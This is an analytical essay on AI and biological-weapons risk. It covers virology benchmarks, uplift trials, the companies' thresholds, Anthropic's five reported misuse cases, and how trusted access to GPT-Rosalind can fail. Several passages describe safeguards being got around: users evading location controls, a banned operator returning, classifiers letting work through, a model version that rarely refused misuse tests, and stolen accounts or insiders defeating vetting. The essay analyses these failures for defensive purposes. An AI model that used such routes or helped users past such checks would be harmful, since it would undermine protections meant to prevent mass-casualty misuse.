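The experts' score looks low partly because the test is hard. A typical question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, many of which require knowledge that people normally gain at the bench. It leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a high score indicates general skill in virology and doesn't show that a model could guide someone through making a weapon.

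Models have improved quickly on this test. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 58%. But on other tests, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did slightly better on questions about human pathogens and worse on molecular biology methods and very specialised biology. SecureBio saw "mixed changes" overall and no distinct step up in biological capability.

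The model also did well on longer tasks. In one evaluation, it had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that described them, which is real research work, though done on a computer. A version without biological safeguards achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the target performance, depending on the task, so it sometimes beat the published tools.

The scores on the knowledge tests exclude questions that the model refused to answer. A model that refuses 40 out of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right scores 60%, although someone who asked all 100 would get only 36 correct answers. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring what a model knows, since a user might find a way round a refusal. But it can produce odd results, as in the April tests, where Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the human pathogen questions after refusing more than 90% of them.

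As SecureBio says, these figures don't describe the help that ordinary users get with all the safeguards in place. They are a better guide to what a trusted user might get, because a developer can switch off classifiers for approved customers. The adjusted score is probably more relevant for GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions.

In April, three SecureBio specialists spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The model tended to discuss concepts but withhold practical details. The specialists judged that this probably limited its value to novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from its help in choosing a research direction. This was expert opinion without a comparison group, but it suggests that trials with novices could miss the people AI helps most.

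### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Both sides of the dispute accept most of these numbers, but disagree about how much protection society gets from the difficulty of laboratory work.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio argue that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people think. They say the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. By their estimates, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a full protocol or recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but maintain that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills.

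They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. But most of those students presumably have teachers. The people in Hong and colleagues' trial had none, and their results give some support to both sides. Fewer than 7% of either group finished the core sequence in eight weeks, but more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because students traditionally learn it from a mentor.

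The central question is whether the simplest route requires only basic skills. This is difficult to settle in public because a convincing demonstration would amount to instructions, so outsiders have to rely on the judgement of specialists, who disagree.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that AI may be lowering one of the most important historical obstacles to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge. For the obstacle itself, they cite a 2014 work by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose book *Barriers to Bioweapons* is among the best-known statements of the sceptical view. She argues that much of the know-how lies in "tricks of the trade" that scientists rarely write down.

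Hong and colleagues are closer to the sceptics. They conclude that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much AI helps with physical laboratory work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark on understanding and modifying laboratory protocols, tested newer models and gives this conclusion some support. The models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse when they needed tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would prefer.

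The researcher writing for METR takes a middle position, arguing that the trial suggests AI posed less risk at the time than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but that companies should still develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

The evidence is limited on both sides. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer, so the case that AI adds little in the laboratory rests heavily on one trial in which nine people finished. Much of the evidence for concern comes from SecureBio, which developed the virology test, co-wrote the study of novices at computers, helped reanalyse the trial and published the essay on tacit knowledge. SecureBio's work is careful and it discloses a good deal, but more results from other groups would help.

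### What would change people's minds

The obvious next step is to repeat the laboratory trial with current models. If novices got correct advice and still failed at the lab work, that would weaken SecureBio's explanation and support the sceptics. The need for tacit knowledge would look like a much weaker defence if many more novices finished with AI than without it. A sceptic could still ask for a trial in which participants also had to find their own materials and complete the whole project in sequence.

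Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

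When the forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished, their median estimate of the risk of the outbreak rose to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill. They don't expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of an AI group would finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030. But these are mostly the same people who overestimated the first trial's results, and they may now be overcorrecting.

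The METR account recommends running such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million, which is small compared with the budgets of the companies involved, and the researcher thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than cost.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists. Such a trial would be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. But it would matter more for Rosalind Biodefense than another trial with novices, because the people inside a vetted organisation, including any who might misuse the model, are likely to be trained already.

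## What OpenAI and Anthropic have warned and reported

OpenAI and Anthropic have to decide how dangerous a model is before they release it, usually without a laboratory trial of that model. So each company sets thresholds in advance, tests new models against them, and adds restrictions if it can't rule out that a model has crossed one. Their warnings therefore reflect both evidence and caution, and readers can easily mistake a precaution for evidence of danger.

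### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. A model at that level could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's o3, which novices used in both studies published in February 2026, was below the High threshold.

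To rate a model, OpenAI combines test results with experts' views on how someone might make a weapon. It acknowledged that this involves "hard-to-test assumptions" and can't definitively predict real-world misuse. A group of senior staff then weighs the remaining risk against the safeguards and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether to release the model. A board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI can delay a release, limit who gets the model or turn off some features. It said it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

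A month later, OpenAI gave its first High rating to ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for High models as a precaution.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It is also Critical if it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention when connected to the right tools and equipment. OpenAI requires strong safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

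OpenAI still places GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the version that most approved customers use, at High rather than Critical.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months before OpenAI. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous uplift (*System card*, 2025). Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, which roughly match OpenAI's.

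| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices with basic training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats | Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without human intervention |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in obtaining and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons that could do catastrophic harm |

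Anthropic explains in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that a model would cross the CB-2 threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. That work spans every stage from designing a weapon to using it.

Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and it treats its leading models as if they do. But for the CB-2 threshold it makes a definite finding, relying heavily on the judgement of experts who have worked with the model.

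In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, specialists developed attack scenarios with a version of the model that had no safeguards, and scored its help from 0 to 4. The biology experts gave it a median score of 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. A score of 4 would mean it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and no expert in Anthropic's tests has yet given a model that score.

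In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams with a specialist in plant disease did slightly better than the three without one, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had a specialist. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. This seems similar to the substitution CB-2 describes, though a competent plant pathologist is much easier to replace than a world-leading weapons specialist, and five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion.

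Anthropic still put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, was badly calibrated on technical questions, and made mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* of 22 September 2026. It treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses.

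In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still rated its ideas as more original than they were. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these results and agrees with the decision, but calls such assessments "ultimately a function of vibes". He wants to know what score would have met the threshold, and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

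That criticism seems right. If Anthropic doesn't name a score beforehand, it can find every new model only slightly better than the last and never have to say that one has crossed the threshold. The evidence is also slow to collect. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, raises the issue of Anthropic's dependence on exercises that take a lot of human work. The most recent automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of was from May 2026.

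Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the threshold used to refer to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now refers to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing a world-leading specialist is a harder test to meet than helping a team.

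Under the old wording, Claude Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold. Anthropic put the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic has acted more cautiously than its CB-2 findings required. It releases its most capable model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In August it cut the number of blocks by about 85%, but *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology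 and toxicology.

### What a precautionary rating means

A company treats a model as High or CB-1 when it can't confidently rule out a dangerous capability. That doesn't show that the model has the capability, much less that it has helped anyone carry out an attack.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in May 2025. That summer, it was among the models available to novices in the laboratory trial that found no significant uplift. The trial was too small to prove the precaution unnecessary, but its result is a reason not to treat the protections as proof of uplift.

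The precaution can still be sensible, because being too lax could cause enormous and irreversible damage, while being too strict would deprive some scientists of a useful tool for a few months. But the rating alone is weak support for the first premise of OpenAI's argument, that AI increases biological risk. To assess that premise, it would help to know whether anyone who might build a weapon is trying to use these models.

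### The five cases Anthropic reported

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published some evidence on that question. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared such evidence before.

The users appeared to be trained scientists, a group that the uplift trials have mostly left out. They used Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries.

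| Case | Apparent user | Claude's part in the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Civilian researchers planning work at a military research institute | A classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application, but Claude later helped edit the group's research documents |
| 2 | A researcher in a credible institution | Several weeks of help with data analysis, study design and writing, all from Anthropic's weakest class of models |
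| 3 | A grant applicant at a state-associated infectious disease laboratory | A complete draft of the application, in about an hour |
| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme with a stated medical aim | Help with a computational research project, mostly without interruption from the classifier |
| 5 | A researcher in a national programme who described largely medical aims | Help with several computational projects, again mostly uninterrupted, and with progress reports that the user wanted kept vague |

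Anthropic does not claim that any of these users meant harm. All of the research could have had a peaceful purpose, such as a vaccine or a new drug. The company's suspicion came largely from the context, including the military institute in the first case and the request for vague descriptions in the fifth. The users had also made an effort to hide their locations.

Even a scientist's honest account of their work might not reveal its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them what the programme was for.

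Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the first case it also told government authorities and the other AI companies affected, and worked with partners to shut down the service the researchers were using. The operator was back within days, and Anthropic was still banning linked accounts in September. The operator also sent another company's model requests that Claude would refuse. The physician and journalist Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic didn't say which model this was or whether it answered. If it did, Claude's refusals may have hindered the researchers very little.

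Anthropic blocked only some of the work in the five projects, although some of the coverage gave the impression that it had blocked all five. Its classifier clearly stopped the original requests in the first case. In the second, it kept the researcher on weaker models, which Anthropic thinks gave limited, mostly clerical help. It didn't block the grant application in the third case, and it let most of the work in the last two go ahead. Anthropic says this was by design, because it had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts doing research that could also lead to medicines.

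Some commentators were much more certain about the cases than Anthropic was. In the New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Dustin Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who had reviewed the report before publication. Weber called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. But Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon.

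Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it wasn't possible to determine what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so scientists have good reason to study them. The US military also funds research on infections that could affect its troops. Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications and funding, their institutions' links, and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme.

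Koblentz accepted that the secrecy could be a warning sign, but it could also mean that scientists in blocked countries wanted the same tools as their competitors elsewhere. He thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. His reading fits the published facts better than Weber's, though Weber may have seen information that isn't public.

The cases are also only the most notable ones. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic didn't say how many of the rest were worrying. The cases also don't show how much Claude sped up or improved the research, because there is no comparison with the same scientists working without it.

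Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that scientists connected to "state actors of concern" are using its models for significant dual-use research, and routinely get past its access controls to do so. It doesn't take them as evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude is making worse. The cases are good evidence of demand for the models but weak evidence of weapons development. They also provide little evidence about the untrained attackers whom High and CB-1 describe.

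### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics say AI companies exaggerate dangers for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies that lobbied for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups are among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that studies such as Anthropic's report on AI-assisted hacking were meant to get open models regulated out of existence.

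Neither critic was talking about biology specifically. In biology, the charge is that the companies warn of a danger and then sell approved customers access to the same technology as the remedy.

Along with its warning in June 2025, OpenAI said it was working on ways to give vetted institutions its most helpful models. It predicted that safety and security would become sectors that "pencil out for investors", and said it would help speed this up. Rosalind Biodefense followed 11 months later. Anthropic, which runs a trusted user programme, took the five cases to suggest that such programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities".

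The prices fit the charge less well. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic lists the same price for both versions, $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. A vetted laboratory therefore pays no more per token for the less restricted model. OpenAI gives the developers in its biodefence programme free access to GPT-Rosalind, though free trials can also attract paying customers.

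Anthropic also gave up business by launching Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Biologists who wanted help with harmless work presumably went elsewhere, and a company that just wanted to advertise its model's skill in biology could have done so without turning them away. The motive for loosening the blocks in August is less clear, since it helped legitimate scientists but was also good for sales.

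Both companies have published information that makes them look worse or their products look less necessary. Anthropic disclosed that its classifier had failed to block much of the work and that a banned operator had returned within days. OpenAI's statement also called for stronger DNA synthesis screening and better detection of new pathogens, neither of which requires buying an OpenAI model.

A company's motives don't determine whether its warning is true, though, and outsiders can check the claim. For biological risk, the outside evidence is mixed. SecureBio's tests confirm that the models know a great deal of virology, but the laboratory trial didn't find significant uplift. Staff from both companies had helped design that trial, so its result suggests they weren't using it to exaggerate the risk.

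Many security specialists share the companies' concern. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 of them, in which 70% thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would be within two to three years. This evidence is only partly independent, because these specialists read the companies' warnings. The US intelligence agencies, which have their own sources, judged in their 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic cites this assessment, which makes the company's suspicion about state-linked research more reasonable but doesn't connect any of the five cases to a weapon.

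Nobody outside Anthropic can verify the cases themselves. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a user of X who complained that Anthropic keeps saying things "that cannot be verified". That is a fair criticism of the published account, though Anthropic had a decent reason to withhold the names, since exposure might harm scientists who had done nothing wrong. Weber and Susan Monarez, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report before its release, but that doesn't mean they checked the account records behind it.

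Self-interest probably explains the companies' choice of remedy better than it explains their warnings. The risk was reasonable to worry about, and both companies accepted some disadvantages because of it. But both sell AI, which gave them a commercial reason to conclude that the right people should have more of it.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the cases and publishing them, but was troubled that it had done so voluntarily. He said no US government policy requires companies to have frontier models evaluated for biological risks to national security. Some rules exist elsewhere, and Anthropic says its risk assessments are meant to comply with a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Inglesby wants the most powerful models to be reviewed for national security risks. A government reviewer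 with access to classified intelligence might also be able to tell whether the laboratories in Anthropic's report belong to weapons programmes, which Anthropic could not determine.

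## Trusted access and how it can fail

OpenAI controls access to GPT-Rosalind mostly by deciding who may use it, whereas with its public models it decides what to answer question by question. Approved users get much less restricted answers, so the safety of the scheme depends on how well OpenAI can tell good customers from bad ones and how quickly it can correct a mistake.

### From application to revocation

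An organisation starts by filling in a form. Besides the government ID check and the questions about public benefit, OpenAI asks for a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by the organisation's own staff, and a named person accountable for safety. The applicant must certify that the answers are accurate.

According to the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card, OpenAI then reviews whether the organisation has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, adequate oversight of its research and the ability to control who logs in. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening, which help OpenAI catch fraudsters and applicants it can't trace to a real organisation. OpenAI doesn't say in the card how many applicants it rejects, which would help show how strict the review is.

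Selected government bodies have a separate route to access for approved uses such as biosafety, biodefence and preparing for epidemics. OpenAI lists the business checks only for non-government applicants, which seems sensible because a national laboratory's existence can be confirmed without a company register. But OpenAI still has to decide which allied agencies to trust, and it doesn't explain how in the card.

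After a customer is approved, a verified owner or administrator of its account must still accept the terms and authorise activation, according to OpenAI's help page. The customer then adds its scientists, if necessary by uploading a list of email addresses, and gives them permission to use the model.

The customer must also limit GPT-Rosalind to people with a legitimate need, give each of them no more access than their job requires, guard against misuse by insiders, and remove anyone who no longer needs the model. It can't share logins or let outsiders use the model through its own service.

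OpenAI watches for signs of weapons work, hacking, unauthorised access, and use outside the approved purpose. It draws on automated classifiers, patterns in an account or organisation, information from the customer and, "where available", review by specialists. If something looks wrong, OpenAI can ask for an explanation, monitor the customer more closely, demand security fixes, or restrict or revoke access.

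### Why so much depends on vetting

OpenAI's public models have two main defences against a dangerous request. The model may refuse it, and a separate classifier may block the answer. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI loosened the refusals, so that the model should refuse only malicious requests, and left out automated real-time blocking of unsafe answers. A classifier can still raise an alarm, but the user may already have the answer by then.

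OpenAI understandably gave up real-time blocking because strict safeguards also stop a lot of harmless work. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measures this with 542 prompts written by specialists. On 29 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused nearly all the hazardous prompts but answered only 37.3% of the benign and borderline ones. By 5 November, it answered 56.7%. A vaccine researcher who can't get answers to four in ten reasonable questions will probably use something else.

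SecureBio sorts its prompts into three groups: biology that everyone should be able to ask about, potentially risky topics for verified researchers only, and a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, which it would restrict. The middle group is the best argument for trusted access, because a public model that answers those questions could also help attackers, while refusing everyone would deprive defenders of useful help. Even SecureBio, one of the more worried organisations in this field, thinks some people should get the answers.

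But it is risky to rely on a model's own refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model, a general OpenAI model, occasionally gave potentially hazardous information when its external safeguards were off. In a more worrying case in the autumn, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off rarely refused the requests in one misuse test, although earlier models had refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout.

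In that case, the extra layer would have protected the public from a fault in the model's training that OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 launched without a layer that could block answers this way. If its training had a similar fault, OpenAI would have to rely on its customers' honesty until someone found the fault.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is also better than GPT-5.5 at working out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, a skill that matters for both medicine and misuse. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write 52 procedures that aren't available online and then introduce realistic mistakes. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 correctly answered 53.3% of the questions about what had gone wrong, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5.5. Many people hoped this kind of practical knowledge would remain hard to get from a chatbot.

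OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such releases, approved the safeguards and found that they sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI calls trusted access "the primary safeguard", so the group's conclusion must depend heavily on the vetting.

### What GPT-Rosalind-6 changed

On 11 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that all eligible organisations would continue to get the latest Rosalind models as they came out. Seven weeks later it documented GPT-Rosalind-6, which only a limited set of organisations in the new Research tier can use. OpenAI could say the others aren't "eligible" for this model, but customers who read the September promise may have expected to get it.

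The change is probably good for safety. Most scientists don't need the strongest model to summarise papers or tidy a data set, so fewer people now have access to it. Both the organisation and the individual user need Research approval. In large companies' workspaces, the model is also off by default for the first two weeks, so an administrator has to choose who gets it.

OpenAI now gives each tier its own biological safeguards, so the arrangements in the June system card may no longer apply to every customer. Monitoring the Discovery tier more strictly makes some sense, since Research customers have passed an additional review and their work would set off more false alarms. But the people with the most capable model are then under looser monitoring, so a mistake in vetting a Research customer would matter more.

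In the addendum for the new model, OpenAI also replaced two of the six biological and chemical safety tests from June with four new ones.

### People, organisations, purposes and requests

A hospital needs a licence to stock morphine. The nurse who gives the drug needs a professional registration, the patient needs a prescription, and a colleague may check the dose. These checks catch different problems. For example, a valid licence won't reveal that someone has drawn up ten times the prescribed dose.

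Trusted access involves screening organisations, people, purposes and individual requests. OpenAI's most visible screening is of organisations. It checks the identity of the person who applies, but its published steps don't include an ID check for every scientist who will use the model. The customer chooses those people. If a company has 300 approved users, OpenAI may have verified the identity of only one or two.

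OpenAI considers the purpose when it reads the application, and later looks for activity that doesn't match it. Individual requests get the least advance scrutiny because the model answers most of them immediately.

### A malicious insider

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had spent years working on anthrax vaccines. He died by suicide in 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

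Some doubts remain about the case against Ivins. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. It also thought the government had overstated the strength of the scientific link to a flask in Ivins's care. The committee wasn't asked to decide whether he was guilty, and the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory. But several of his colleagues never accepted the FBI's conclusion. Investigators had also spent years pursuing another scientist, formerly at Fort Detrick, whom the Justice Department later cleared.

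If the FBI was right, Ivins would have passed most of the checks in a trusted access scheme. He worked for a real institution with a defensive mission, had the right qualifications and needed anthrax for his job. A more thorough check on him personally might have helped. A panel of mostly psychiatrists, which accepted the FBI's conclusion, later found that his mental health history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the authorities had known about it. But an AI company can't see its customers' medical records, and most people would not want it to.

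Whether or not Ivins was guilty, any scheme that gives dangerous tools to experts will sometimes give them to an expert who is, or later becomes, a danger. Checking each request would catch such a person only if they asked for something plainly outside their work. The best hope is probably a colleague who notices something is wrong and has somewhere to report it.

OpenAI states what it expects of employers in the terms of a separate scheme, which gives vetted organisations access to its general models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks customers to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats. It also asks about basic controls, such as regular reviews of who has access, splitting sensitive duties between people, and background checks where appropriate.

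These rules are sensible for a university or a large drug company but less convincing for a start-up with five employees, where the person who watches for insider threats could easily be one.

### A stolen account

Someone who steals an approved scientist's login is treated as that scientist. OpenAI has already checked the organisation, approved the project and perhaps seen the applicant's passport, but none of these checks help once another person is using the account.

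Customers therefore have to use strong login controls and remove former employees promptly. OpenAI warns that if a user has two roles in a workspace, one role can grant a permission that the other has switched off. An honest administrator could therefore give an employee access to GPT-Rosalind by mistake.

Someone who steals an account is likely to behave differently from its owner. To protect sensitive biological data, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, suggest looking for a login from an unexpected country, a sudden jump in the amount someone downloads, or suspicious downloads in the week before an employee leaves. None of this requires anyone to read the user's research. But without a good record of normal behaviour, such systems will flag many legitimate scientists, such as those logging in from a conference abroad.

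The same methods are weaker against insiders, who can carry on with their usual habits.

Under the terms for general models, a customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access. The 24 hours start only when the customer notices something, and a thief with a list of prepared questions might need only an afternoon. The thief would get answers but not the model itself, which stays on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI can shut the account.

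### A legitimate laboratory doing risky work

The hardest case for trusted access may be one in which everyone is honest. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, one of the first partners, plans to build GPT-Rosalind into a system for engineering proteins. OpenAI says the uses will include developing drugs and "emerging biothreat characterization", or working out what a new biological threat can do. OpenAI has also approved biological threat assessment as a government use.

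Defenders need to understand threats, and there is no reason to think this laboratory's work is unsafe. In general, though, a more precise description of a threat is also more useful to an attacker. Risky experiments can also cause harm by accident, even when the scientists mean well.

Checks on people and organisations do almost nothing here, because both are respectable and would rightly pass. The purpose matters much more, but descriptions of it are often too broad. "Pandemic preparedness" could mean forecasting hospital admissions or running an experiment that would be disastrous if a pathogen escaped. OpenAI bans dangerous gain-of-function research, which settles the clearest cases, but scientists can still disagree about whether a particular experiment meets the definition.

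OpenAI says its reviewers consider both an activity's risk and its apparent purpose. Anthropic had to make the same judgement in the five cases it reported in September, and could not determine the purpose even though it had the users' conversations.

A laboratory's own safety committee can usually judge a project better than OpenAI can, because the committee can inspect the building and question the scientists, while OpenAI sees mostly text. OpenAI reserves the right to ask customers for more information, so it could ask for proof of the committee's approval when a project becomes more dangerous.

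### How much vetting and monitoring can reduce the risk

Suppose 10,000 people want to use a model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, independently of the rest. (These numbers are made up, because nobody knows the real ones.) The chance that all of them are honest is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one is malicious.

If vetting removes nine in ten malicious people, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 10%. The table shows two variations.

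| Situation | Average number who get through | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 users, no vetting | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 users, vetting removes nine in ten | 0.1 | 10% |
| The same, and monitoring stops half of the rest in time | 0.05 | 5% |
| 100,000 users, vetting removes nine in ten, no monitoring | 1 | 63% |

Vetting greatly reduces the risk in this example, but a tenfold increase in users cancels that benefit. As OpenAI opens GPT-Rosalind to more organisations and countries, it has to get better at vetting just to keep the risk the same.

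The example leaves out a lot. Malicious users may not be independent, since a front company could bring in 20 at once. A successful attack would also take skill, materials and luck as well as good advice. And some malicious users could have got similar help from another model, so OpenAI's mistake would make little difference in those cases.

Vetting can also reject honest applicants, which the table doesn't show. If OpenAI wrongly rejected 5% of them, it would turn away about 500 people to stop, on average, 0.9 malicious applicants. That could still be worthwhile if a malicious applicant might cause a pandemic, but a lot of research would be lost.

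Monitoring has the same problem. If it flagged 1% of honest users over a year, that would be 100 people. With an average of 0.1 malicious users left after vetting, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for every real one, even if the system caught every malicious user. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms in a row are likely to start dismissing alerts too quickly.

Still, unlike vetting, monitoring can catch people who become malicious after OpenAI has approved them, and it can connect requests that look harmless individually. It may also deter people who know that their employer could see what they asked. Its main weakness, at least without real-time blocking, is that users keep what they have learned after OpenAI cuts them off.

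Privacy makes monitoring harder. Drug companies don't want strangers reading about their unpublished discoveries, but a reviewer who can't see the details will struggle to tell a vaccine project from a dangerous one. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing in August to detect misuse while protecting customers' sensitive conversations. Such a system could help find suspicious activity, but a person will probably still have to look at the research to decide what that activity means.

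### The defenders who can't get in

Every access requirement that hinders attackers also hinders small laboratories. A large drug company already has a security department, a compliance office and someone assigned to guard against insider threats. A public-health laboratory with eight staff and an unreliable internet connection may have none of these, even if it is the first to see patients with a new disease.

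This matters particularly for biodefence because an outbreak can start anywhere. When OpenAI launched the programme in May, an Ebola outbreak was under way, and OpenAI gave access to CEPI, the international vaccine partnership, partly to help with such epidemics. Help for a big international body may eventually reach local laboratories, but it doesn't let their scientists ask their own questions.

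Capable defenders can also lose access because of their nationality. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that Anthropic took two new models offline in June to comply with a directive from President Trump that blocked foreign nationals from using them. The dispute was about hacking rather than biology, but it showed that a government can suddenly shut out foreign scientists, even those a company has carefully vetted.

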